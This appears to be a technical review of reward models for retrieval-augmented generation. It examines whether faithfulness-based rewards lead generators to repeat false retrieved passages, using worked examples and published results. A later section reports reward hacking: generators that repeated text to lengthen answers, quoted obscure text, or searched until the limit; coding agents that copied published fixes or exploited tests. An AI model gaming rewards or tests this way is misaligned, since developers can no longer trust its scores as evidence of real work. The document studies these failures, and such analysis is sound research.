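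Hiding the documents raised the RAGferee models' scores by 22 to 30 points. The models could evidently pick out the true answer without the documents, but chose the false one when they saw them. A scorer that checked only faithfulness would do about as badly as the models did with the documents, since some passage supports each answer in a conflict pair, and more passages may support the false one. Coman and colleagues did not test the underlying models before training, so RAGferee training may not have caused all of this deference to the documents, but the general reward models show no comparable deference.

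Coman and colleagues instead argue that RAG-RewardBench may mostly measure general preferences between answers, and that its documents often don't help in judging them. This is a reasonable explanation of the general models' results. It is less convincing for the RAGferee models on the conflict pairs, because a model trained to follow documents should do worse when it reads false ones.

Accuracy drops similarly on the harmlessness pairs, some of which test whether an answer leaks private data. The RAGferee models chose the better answer 81% to 94% of the time without the documents but only 48% to 52% with them. An answer that repeats private data from the documents is still faithful to them.

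### A reward model with separate labels for faithfulness and truth

Ma and colleagues trained their Thinking-supervised Reward Model (September 2025) on both faithfulness and correctness labels. The model takes a question, the retrieved documents and an answer divided into numbered sentences. For each sentence, it outputs a faithfulness label, a reason and a correctness label, in that order. The annotators who checked the facts also wrote a short reason for each correctness label, starting from the faithfulness label. The model first learns to imitate the whole sequence.

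In their *1984* example, the answer takes the year of publication, 1949, for the year of writing. A good output would be:

1. Faithfulness: 0, because the document gives the date of publication, not of writing.
2. Reason: Orwell wrote the novel in 1948, so the answer confuses the two dates.
3. Correctness: 0.

Ma and colleagues worry that a model given only the final 0 might treat the document as false. The document is true, but the answer misrepresents it.

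A faithfulness label of 1 with a correctness label of 0 can indicate that the passage is false, because if a sentence says only what the passage says and is still false, the passage must be false too. This holds only if faithfulness is defined strictly, and the model's instructions count reasonable inferences as faithful. If the model labeled as faithful the inference that a work published in 1949 was written in 1949, it would output 1 for faithfulness and 0 for correctness, and a developer who read this as a warning about the passage would discard a true document.

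After this first stage, reinforcement learning trains the model further, with a reward for each sentence of

$$r = c + 0.5f$$

where *c* scores the correctness label and *f* the faithfulness label. Suppose each is 1 if the label matches the annotator's and 0 if it doesn't, and the annotators gave the *1984* sentence 0 for both. Then the output above earns 1.5. Labelling the sentence faithful but incorrect earns 1, unfaithful but correct earns 0.5, and faithful and correct earns nothing. So *f* rewards the model for judging faithfulness accurately, not for favouring faithful answers.

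Ma and colleagues also added a bonus for correctly marking a sentence as incorrect and a penalty for missing an incorrect one, because 86.86% of the sentences in their data are correct and a model can do well by marking nearly every sentence as correct. Reinforcement learning with *c* alone made the model worse than it had been after the first stage. Adding *f* improved only its ability to find the worst answer to a question. Only the version with the bonus improved on both of the measures below.

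| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole answers | 0.256 | 32.2 |
| Trained on sentence correctness (process reward model) | 0.319 | 34.8 |
| Both labels, no reasons | 0.324 | 34.8 |
| Both labels and reasons | 0.338 | 36.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9 |

An F1 score of 0.345 is low. Marking every sentence as incorrect would score about 0.22, because 12.14% of the test sentences are incorrect. The test has about four answers per question, so picking at random would find the worst one about a quarter of the time.

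The published F1 scores for correct and incorrect sentences imply that the full method caught about 30% of the 1,123 incorrect sentences in the test set, and that about 41% of the sentences it flagged were incorrect. The process reward model caught about 26%, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were incorrect. The full method caught some 45 more errors but raised nearly 90 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile if missing an error is worse than rechecking a correct sentence.

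Unlike the annotators, the reward model can't search the web. It has only the documents and its parametric knowledge, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Training can teach it when to discount a document, but the 1,919 training questions can't supply the facts it needs for other questions. A larger or newer model would have more parametric knowledge and might score higher.

In one published example, the model identified an error in the retrieved documents. The documents state that under the E-Commerce Law a seller who fails to deliver must pay the buyer three to ten times the price, and the answer repeats this. The model labelled the sentence faithful but incorrect, on the grounds that the law sets no such ratio. Ma and colleagues do not report how often the model identifies errors of this kind. The F1 score covers every kind of incorrect sentence, including those that misreport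 an accurate document.

### Legal reward models and abstention

Lawyers need answers they can trace to a source, so an unsupported answer is risky even when it is true. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, by Franzone, Noël and colleagues (September 2026), introduces LegalRewardBench, a benchmark for this problem. It starts from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage.

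For each question, the researchers assembled six contexts of ten passages. Three contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, none from the supporting passage's part of the source book, so the right response was to abstain. The distractors were random, shared keywords with the question, or resembled it in meaning. Four generators answered every question from every context, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, labelled the 2,400 answers.

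A fixed order of criteria then turns the labels into preferences. If the context contains the supporting passage, an attempted answer ranks above a refusal. Between two attempts, the more faithful one ranks higher, with ties broken by correctness and then completeness. If the supporting passage is missing, a refusal ranks above any attempt. Of the 1,220 resulting pairs, 957 were decided by whether to answer, 169 by faithfulness, 56 by correctness and 38 by completeness. The test set contains only four correctness pairs.

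LegalRewardBench therefore mainly measures whether a reward model can recognise sufficient context. None of its passages has been falsified. If one had been, the order of criteria would favour an answer repeating the falsehood over a true answer contradicting it.

Franzone and colleagues fine-tuned small models with DPO and scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. In the original pairs, refusals were about 11 tokens long and answers around 100, so they had Ministral-8B write longer versions of the short texts. The table shows how Ministral-8B scored as a reward model after training on different pairs; guessing would score 50%.

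| Training pairs | LegalRewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6 |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9 |
| General and original legal pairs | 66.0 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8 |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9 |

The 25.6-point gain in the last row probably overstates the improvement. Ministral-8B rewrote texts in both the training and test pairs using the same prompts, so the reward model may have learned to recognise their style. The rewriting also changed what some pairs test. Where the worse response had been an unjustified refusal, the prompt instructed Ministral-8B to replace it with a confident answer from general legal knowledge that ignored the context. Some of those answers may well be true, but the reward model learns to reject them anyway.

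Gains on other material are more modest. On held-out pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, the same training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 56.8% to 72.7%, and from 30% to 78% on justified refusals. On 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model chose "Yes" almost every time. Two Qwen models gained only 2 to 3 points on the housing questions, and Ministral-8B's gain of 4.3 points on 117 bar exam questions is within the margin of error.

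### Attention to the relevant text

A reward model may also neglect the context. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on conversations and then masked the context, starting from the beginning. Masking 90% of it lowered accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%. This small drop somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because the text nearest the answer remained, and they found that the relevant information tends to be there.

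Their method, AttnRM, acts directly on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the model's output. A separate language model first marks the segments of the context that matter for judging the answer. Training then maximises

$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \beta Z - \gamma J$$

The first term is the usual one for preference pairs, where *r_w* and *r_l* are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. *Z* is the average attention to the marked segments, and *J* measures how unevenly that attention is spread over their tokens. Without *J*, the model could raise the average by concentrating attention on a few tokens. The researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2.

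On four sets of preferences unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The benefit was larger for summaries, where the source text matters more. A generator trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 29%.

Dou and colleagues worked with conversations and posts to summarise, not retrieved passages. AttnRM should help when a reward model misses the sentence that refutes an answer. But it cannot check whether the marked text is true, and the RAGferee results suggest that closer attention to a false passage could make the scores worse.

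### Consistency across prompts

An LLM judge's verdict can change with the criteria in its prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, use this to train a judge without human labels or a stronger model. Their method, ConsJudge, combines four criteria (hallucination, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with the reference answer) into eight different prompts. The judge sees a question, its reference answer and several candidates, and names the best and the worst under each prompt, with reasons. An embedding model turns each of the *k* = 8 judgments into a list of numbers *e*, and the consistency of judgment *i* is its average similarity to all of them:

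$$S_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

DPO then trains the judge to prefer the most consistent judgment over the least consistent one. Average similarity between judgments rose from 0.75–0.84 to 0.89–0.93. These scores don't measure accuracy. If the judge tends to make the same error under all eight prompts, the least consistent judgment may be the only correct one.

Liu and colleagues also had the judges select the best of several answers from a small generator and measured the accuracy of the selected answers on three question sets.

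| Judge | Full method | Training pairs chosen at random | No reference answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 | 50.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.6 | 53.3 | 46.6 |

Choosing the pairs by consistency added 1.9 points for one judge and 0.3 for the other, while including the reference answer added 11.3 and 7.1. A RAG system in use has no reference answer, so the last column better indicates how ConsJudge would perform there. The reference answer is available when training a generator, and using ConsJudge as the reward model for that training raised a Llama 3 8B generator's average score from 63.6 to 65.7.

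An example from the ConsJudge paper shows the risk of relying on reference answers. The question asks for the virulence factors of anthrax, but the reference answer is "Bacillus anthracis", the bacterium itself. The untrained judge chose an answer that lists lethal factor, edema factor and an antiphagocytic factor, which is essentially right. ConsJudge chose a vaguer answer that names the bacterium, and Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement.

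### What the labels reward and what they cost

| Method | Who supplies the labels | What the labels reward | Main reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee | DeepSeek-V3 | Agreement with the documents, justified refusal | 496 GPU-hours for the data, 3 to 8 to train each model |
| Thinking-supervised Reward Model | Human annotators, with web searches | Accurate judgments of both faithfulness and truth | Two human labels for each of 93,322 sentences, about 3,600 GPU-hours of training |
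| Legal reward models | GPT-OSS-120B, using expert reference answers | Mostly answering only when the context is sufficient | 100 expert-written questions, 88 GPU-hours in all |
| AttnRM | Existing human preferences, with a language model to mark relevant text | General preference, attention to relevant text | A language model's pass over the training contexts |
| ConsJudge | The judge itself | Agreement between its own judgments | Eight judgments and a reference answer per question |

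The GPU-hours are only a rough guide because the teams used different chips. The human work is probably the larger expense for Ma and colleagues. If checking a sentence against outside sources took two minutes on average, checking the whole dataset would take about 3,100 hours, not counting the faithfulness labels.

Correctness labels also go out of date, so someone has to check them again later. A faithfulness label is permanent because the source text doesn't change. The claim that a vaccine trial is under way in Oxford will still agree with the 2006 article after the trial has ended and the claim is no longer true.

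Labels from language models may be less reliable than they seem. Coman and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments, and no legal expert checked the labels in LegalRewardBench. When four language models labelled the legal answers independently, their agreement on faithfulness was only 0.38, where 0 is chance, partly because nearly all the answers were faithful. Their agreement on correctness was 0.77, which suggests that comparing an answer with a reference is easier than deciding whether ten passages support it.

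Correctness labels need not take much work if a trusted reference answer already exists. Researchers could falsify passages for such questions, as Bi and colleagues did to teach faithfulness, but mark the true answer as the better one. They would also need to include pairs with accurate passages that correct a common misconception, or the reward model might just learn to rely on memorized facts. None of the five methods trains on pairs like these. Creating them would take much less work than checking 93,322 sentences by hand, but a model trained on them might learn to detect signs of artificial editing, which wouldn't help it with an unedited passage that is out of date, such as an old news article.

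## What happens when the scores select answers or train the generator

A reward model that checks only faithfulness can make a RAG system much more accurate overall but nearly useless on questions where the retrieved passage is false. This happens when the scores select among finished answers, and training the generator on the scores can teach it the same behaviour. Several teams have trained generators on rewards designed for retrieved text, and the generators mostly improved on the teams' own tests, but none of these tests separately measured how a generator handles false passages.

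### Choosing the best of several answers

Jin and colleagues tested whether reward models that score well on RAG-RewardBench also pick better answers. They took 200 multi-hop questions from each of HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 32 answers to each question, and seven reward models each picked the best one. The reward models' scores on the benchmark's multi-hop pairs had an average correlation of 0.80 with how much their choices improved the answers.

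This figure is imprecise because it comes from only seven reward models. A single correlation of 0.80 from seven points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.97. Averaging over two generators and two question sets probably doesn't narrow the interval much, because the same seven models appear each time. The measure of improvement was recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, so a response that gave both the right fact and a wrong one could get full credit.

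The result also doesn't extend to false passages, because the selection test used none of the false documents from the conflict pairs. The multi-hop score can't replace the conflict score either, because InternLM2-20B-Reward slightly outperforms Nemotron-70B-Reward on the multi-hop pairs (67.6% against 66.0%) but is about 30 points behind it on the conflict pairs.

### How selection can hide a failure

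Suppose 5% of passages are false and each answer follows its passage with probability 0.6. An answer is right exactly when it follows a true passage or departs from a false one. A single answer is then right 60% of the time with a true passage and 40% of the time with a false one, or 59% of the time overall.

Now the generator writes *N* answers, and a perfect faithfulness scorer picks one that follows the passage if there is one. The chance that none of them does is 0.4 to the power *N*, so overall accuracy is

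$$0.95\,(1 - 0.4^N) + 0.05 \times 0.4^N$$

With four answers, accuracy is 97.4% on true passages and 2.6% on false ones, or 92.7% overall. The table compares the percentage of right answers from this scorer with that from one that recognises true answers perfectly.

| Answers per question | Faithfulness scorer, overall | Faithfulness scorer, false passages | Truth scorer, overall | Truth scorer, false passages |
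|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 16.0 | 83.0 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 2.6 | 96.9 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 98.3 |

With four answers, the two scorers are about 4 points apart overall but 84 points apart on false passages. In a test of 200 questions, only about ten would have a false passage, so a developer who looked at overall accuracy would see a large improvement and could easily miss the failure.

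Picking the highest-scoring answer can also undo a generator's resistance to false passages. If the generator followed false passages 30% of the time, a single answer would be right 70% of the time. But if the reward model always preferred answers that follow the false passage, the top-scoring of four independent answers would be right only 24% of the time, since all four would have to be right.

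The example treats the answers as independent, but a generator often gives nearly the same answer every time, and then selection changes little. It also assumes that the generator follows true and false passages with the same probability, 0.6, although models tend to follow true ones more often. A real answer can depart from a false passage and still be wrong, and the example leaves out abstention, conflicting passages and the scorer's own mistakes. More realistic assumptions would change the numbers, but selection will still lower accuracy on false passages whenever the generator sometimes corrects them and the scorer rates the uncorrected answers higher.

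Generating more answers makes this worse, because it becomes more likely that at least one follows the passage. Coding agents show a similar effect. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much these agents exploit the tests that score their programs. Letting them search more candidate programs did not reliably remove the problem, and the most severe cases often got worse. A longer search finds more real improvements, but also more programs that score well without being better.

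### Training on preferences for the retrieved text

Training can have the same effect without any selection when the system is in use. Take the generator from the example and give each answer a reward of 1 if it follows the passage and 0 if it doesn't. Let β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, be 0.5. For the ideal generator under this objective, the odds of following a passage rise from 1.5 to

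$$1.5 \times e^{1/0.5} \approx 11.1$$

which is a probability of about 92%. Overall accuracy rises from 59% to 88%, and accuracy on false passages falls from 40% to 8%. A smaller β would push both figures further.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, trained generators on preferences of this kind. They collected 35,000 pairs of responses to three tasks: answering questions from web passages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising BBC articles. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the better response in each pair, giving most weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness. Their definition of hallucination says that if the context contradicts what the model learned in training, the model "should adhere to the retrieval reference". A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would therefore score an answer that repeats a false passage higher than one that corrects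 it.

The resulting reward model agreed with 84.3% of the labels on held-out pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best existing model Zhang and colleagues tried. To train a generator, they had it write 16 responses to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. In the example above, practically all of these best-of-16 responses would follow the passage, whether the passage was true or false.

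After one round of training, o3-mini preferred the trained version of Mistral 7B to the original in 68.4% of comparisons, and human annotators preferred it in 66% of 150 comparisons. This is good evidence that training with the reward model made the generator's answers better fit the criteria behind the labels. But o3-mini and the annotators applied those same criteria, so if training had made the generator more willing to repeat falsehoods, they would have counted this as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not test with false passages.

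### Rewarding dependence on a document

*CTRL-RAG* measures how much an answer depends on its evidence. Its contrastive likelihood reward compares the probability of an answer given all the documents with its probability after one of them is gone. With *D* for all the documents and *D*⁺ for those that annotators marked as supporting the reference answer, the evidential contribution of an answer *y* is

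$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

The minimum picks out the supporting document whose removal hurts the answer most. If *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and τ a small threshold, the reward is

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{E}(y) / \sqrt{T} & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the 2006 article on bird flu is the only supporting document. The answer "A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford" might have a log-probability of −4 with the article and −20 without it, so the article's contribution is 16. If the answer is 16 tokens long, the reward is 4. The article makes the answer "The Oxford trial ended years ago" less probable, so its contribution to that answer is negative and the reward is zero.

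The paper acknowledges that the reward can favour "faithfully wrong" answers, and so combines it with a correctness reward that checks for the known reference answer. It first rescales the likelihood reward to run from 0 to 1 within each group of answers to the same question. The choice between adding the two rewards and multiplying them matters a good deal when the supporting document is false but the reference answer is right:

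| Reward | Most faithful answer, repeats the falsehood | Correct answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood reward alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, with equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 |

The product, which the paper adopts, no longer rewards the generator for repeating the falsehood, but it doesn't reward correcting it either. The training method uses differences between the rewards for answers in a group, so if every answer earns zero, the generator learns nothing from that question.

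This assumes that the false document is the one marked as supporting. If the true document is marked instead and a false one is among the distractors, the reward favours answers that depend on the true document. The generator might then learn to choose between them, but only because an annotator had already marked the right source. *CTRL-RAG* takes its training questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which include such labels, but documents from a live web search don't come with them.

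On a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from relying on memory, the likelihood reward raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 84.5% to 89.5%. A correctness reward alone raised it to 85.9%. The benchmark measures how well a model uses its documents, so a model can score well and still do poorly when the documents are false. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the reward may penalise a correct answer that contradicts an erroneous document.

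Another concern is that the model's answers without the key document became steadily less probable during training, which the paper interprets as a shift away from parametric knowledge. Yet the model's accuracy on questions without any documents hardly changed, so it seems to have kept its knowledge but relied on it less when documents were available.

### Rewards for quoting and for reasoning

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, reward a model for the passages it quotes while reasoning about a long document. A second, frozen language model measures how hard it is to predict each quotation *s*. Its average loss per token is L(*s*) without any context and L(*s* | *x*, *c*) with the question *x* and the document *c*, and the reward is the share of the difficulty that the context removes:

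$$r = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

Any rare text in the document could score well by this formula, whether or not it helps answer the question. To test this, Yu, Chen and colleagues put two facts with random identifiers in a document and switched the question from one to the other, leaving the document and both quotations unchanged. The fact the question asked about always received the higher reward, even when they swapped the positions of the two facts. Irrelevant quotations also earned positive rewards, but smaller ones.

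The check shows that the reward responds to relevance, but it can't show whether the reward responds to truth, because a random identifier is neither true nor false outside the document. The formula may sometimes give a false sentence a higher reward than a true one. Suppose the frozen model assigns a loss of 1.0 to a sentence giving Bong Joon-ho's true birth year and 2.0 to a sentence giving a false year. If a document containing either sentence brings its loss down to 0.2, the reward is 0.8 for quoting the true sentence and 0.9 for quoting the false one, because the false one was initially harder to predict.

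*LongR* limits the damage by also awarding 2 points for a correct final answer, compared with at most 1 for quotations. A model that quoted a false sentence but gave the true answer would earn the highest total reward. On a benchmark of long documents, the quotation reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 31.8 to 36.2 with the same prompts, but the evaluation did not separately test documents that contain errors.

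*Beyond Correctness* applies a similar idea to search agents, which decide what to look up. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus a reward weighted at 0.05 if its reasoning follows from the text it has just retrieved. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the faithfulness of the reasoning rose from 0.608 to 0.697. The gain in accuracy is small, but three training runs gave 44.2% to 44.6%, so it is probably not due to chance in a single run.

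When the retrieved text is false, the small faithfulness reward favours reasoning that accepts it, because contradicting the text counts as unfaithful. But the reward for a correct answer is far larger, so an agent that knows the text is false, or finds a better source by searching again, should still gain by rejecting it if the reference answer is right. *Beyond Correctness* did not test this. Its agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where false passages are probably uncommon.

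### Training on judgments of correctness

The Thinking-supervised Reward Model comes closest to rewarding truth without a reference answer. It judges whether each sentence of an answer is faithful and whether it is true. Ma and colleagues used its correctness judgments to train a 32-billion-parameter generator, along with a second reward model that compares the usefulness of whole answers. They report that correctness improved by up to 30.3% and usefulness by up to 35%.

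GPT-4.1 graded the results on two Chinese test sets: 94 difficult queries from Tencent's search engine and 100 from CRUD, a public RAG dataset. In the table, "fully correct" is the number of answers with no incorrect sentences, and "sentences" is the average percentage of correct sentences per answer.

| Rewards used in training | Tencent, fully correct | Tencent, sentences | CRUD, fully correct | CRUD, sentences |
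|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 48 | 88.8 | 66 | 90.8 |
| Usefulness only | 53 | 86.7 | 76 | 91.8 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 88.8 | 84 | 89.5 |
| Both | 59 | 91.6 | 86 | 94.9 |

The 30.3% is the relative increase from 66 to 86 on CRUD with both reward models. The correctness reward alone reaches 84 on CRUD, but it adds only two fully correct answers on the difficult Tencent queries. No simple comparison in the published results gives the 35% figure.

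In the third row, the correctness reward produced 18 more fully correct answers on CRUD, but the average share of correct sentences fell. The 16 answers that still contained an error must have been much worse, with about 34% of their sentences correct, compared with 73% for the 34 flawed answers before training. Shorter answers could explain this, because a one-sentence answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Ma and colleagues warn that a concise answer can be correct but contain too little information, which is why they added the second reward model.

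When a passage is false, this reward favours departing from it only if the reward model detects the falsehood. The model's published scores imply that it marks about 94% of correct sentences as correct, but also about 70% of incorrect ones. If a sentence earns 1 point when marked correct and 0 otherwise, a correct sentence earns on average only 0.24 points more than an incorrect one, compared with 1 point more under a perfect judge. The difference is small, but it favours correct sentences, and a generator can learn from it over thousands of queries.

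The advantage of being right may well be smaller than 0.24 for sentences copied from a false passage, because the documents the reward model reads support those sentences. Ma and colleagues annotated such cases when they built the reward model but did not grade them separately when they tested the generator.

### Raising the reward without improving the answers

A generator in training may earn reward in ways its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened with variants of two of the methods above. In *CTRL-RAG*, without the division by √*T*, the generator learned to repeat itself until it reached the maximum length, because each extra token could add to the reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues compared the *LongR* reward with one based on the absolute reduction in loss, which led the model to quote long or obscure text. The 8-billion-parameter model did no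 better with that variant than with no reward for quoting.

*Beyond Correctness* has the most direct evidence on search agents. Applying the faithfulness reward from the start of training made the agent's reasoning more faithful than the final method did (0.766 against 0.697), but the agent answered fewer questions correctly (43.3% against 44.7%). The paper attributes this to reward hacking. To avoid it, the final method rewards only correct answers for the first pass through the data, then phases in the faithfulness reward. The evidence for hacking is thin, because the agent trained without the faithfulness reward scored slightly lower still, at 43.1%. The results do show that a large gain in faithfulness can bring almost no gain in accuracy, even when the retrieved text is mostly sound.

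An existing agent trained with a reward for following a set output format was slightly more accurate than the version without that reward, but its faithfulness score was 0.363, compared with 0.608. The agent trained with the reward often started another search without discussing what it had just read, and tended to keep searching until it reached the search limit.

Retrieval can itself give the generator a shortcut to the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that had to fix bugs in software projects. Some found the published fix and built theirs from it, so passing the tests did not show that they could work out a fix from the bug report. Similarly, a search agent trained on a public question set could find a page that lists the answers. It would earn the full correctness reward with answers that are faithful to a retrieved page, but it would learn little about weighing evidence.

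### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better generator

In 2024 it seemed that a more accurate reward model often doesn't produce a better generator. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to write long answers from several passages. They used reward models of varying accuracy for relevance, factuality and completeness. For all three qualities, the best generators came from reward models of moderate accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

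The experiment is a weak basis for a general rule. The reward models for factuality covered only a narrow range of accuracy, from 64% to 77%, and the model that graded the generators' factuality was only 77.8% accurate. A generator could have scored well by making errors that the grader missed.

Most later results suggest the opposite. The positive correlation of 0.80 that Jin and colleagues found is weaker evidence because it concerns selecting answers, which cannot overfit a generator because it doesn't change one. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with frozen scoring models of 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, and it scored 34.6, 36.2 and 36.8 respectively. The difference between the last two scores is within the variation between repeated evaluations, and a larger scorer is not necessarily more accurate, but there is no sign that a stronger scorer did harm.

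For RAG, the types of error behind an accuracy figure also matter. Suppose a benchmark pairs an answer that follows the passage with one that departs from it, and 5% of the passages are false, as in the selection example. A perfect faithfulness scorer would choose the true answer in 95% of the pairs. It would rank above a scorer that chose the true answer 90% of the time, whether the passage was true or false, but it would choose the false answer for every false passage. The other scorer would do so for only 10% of them.
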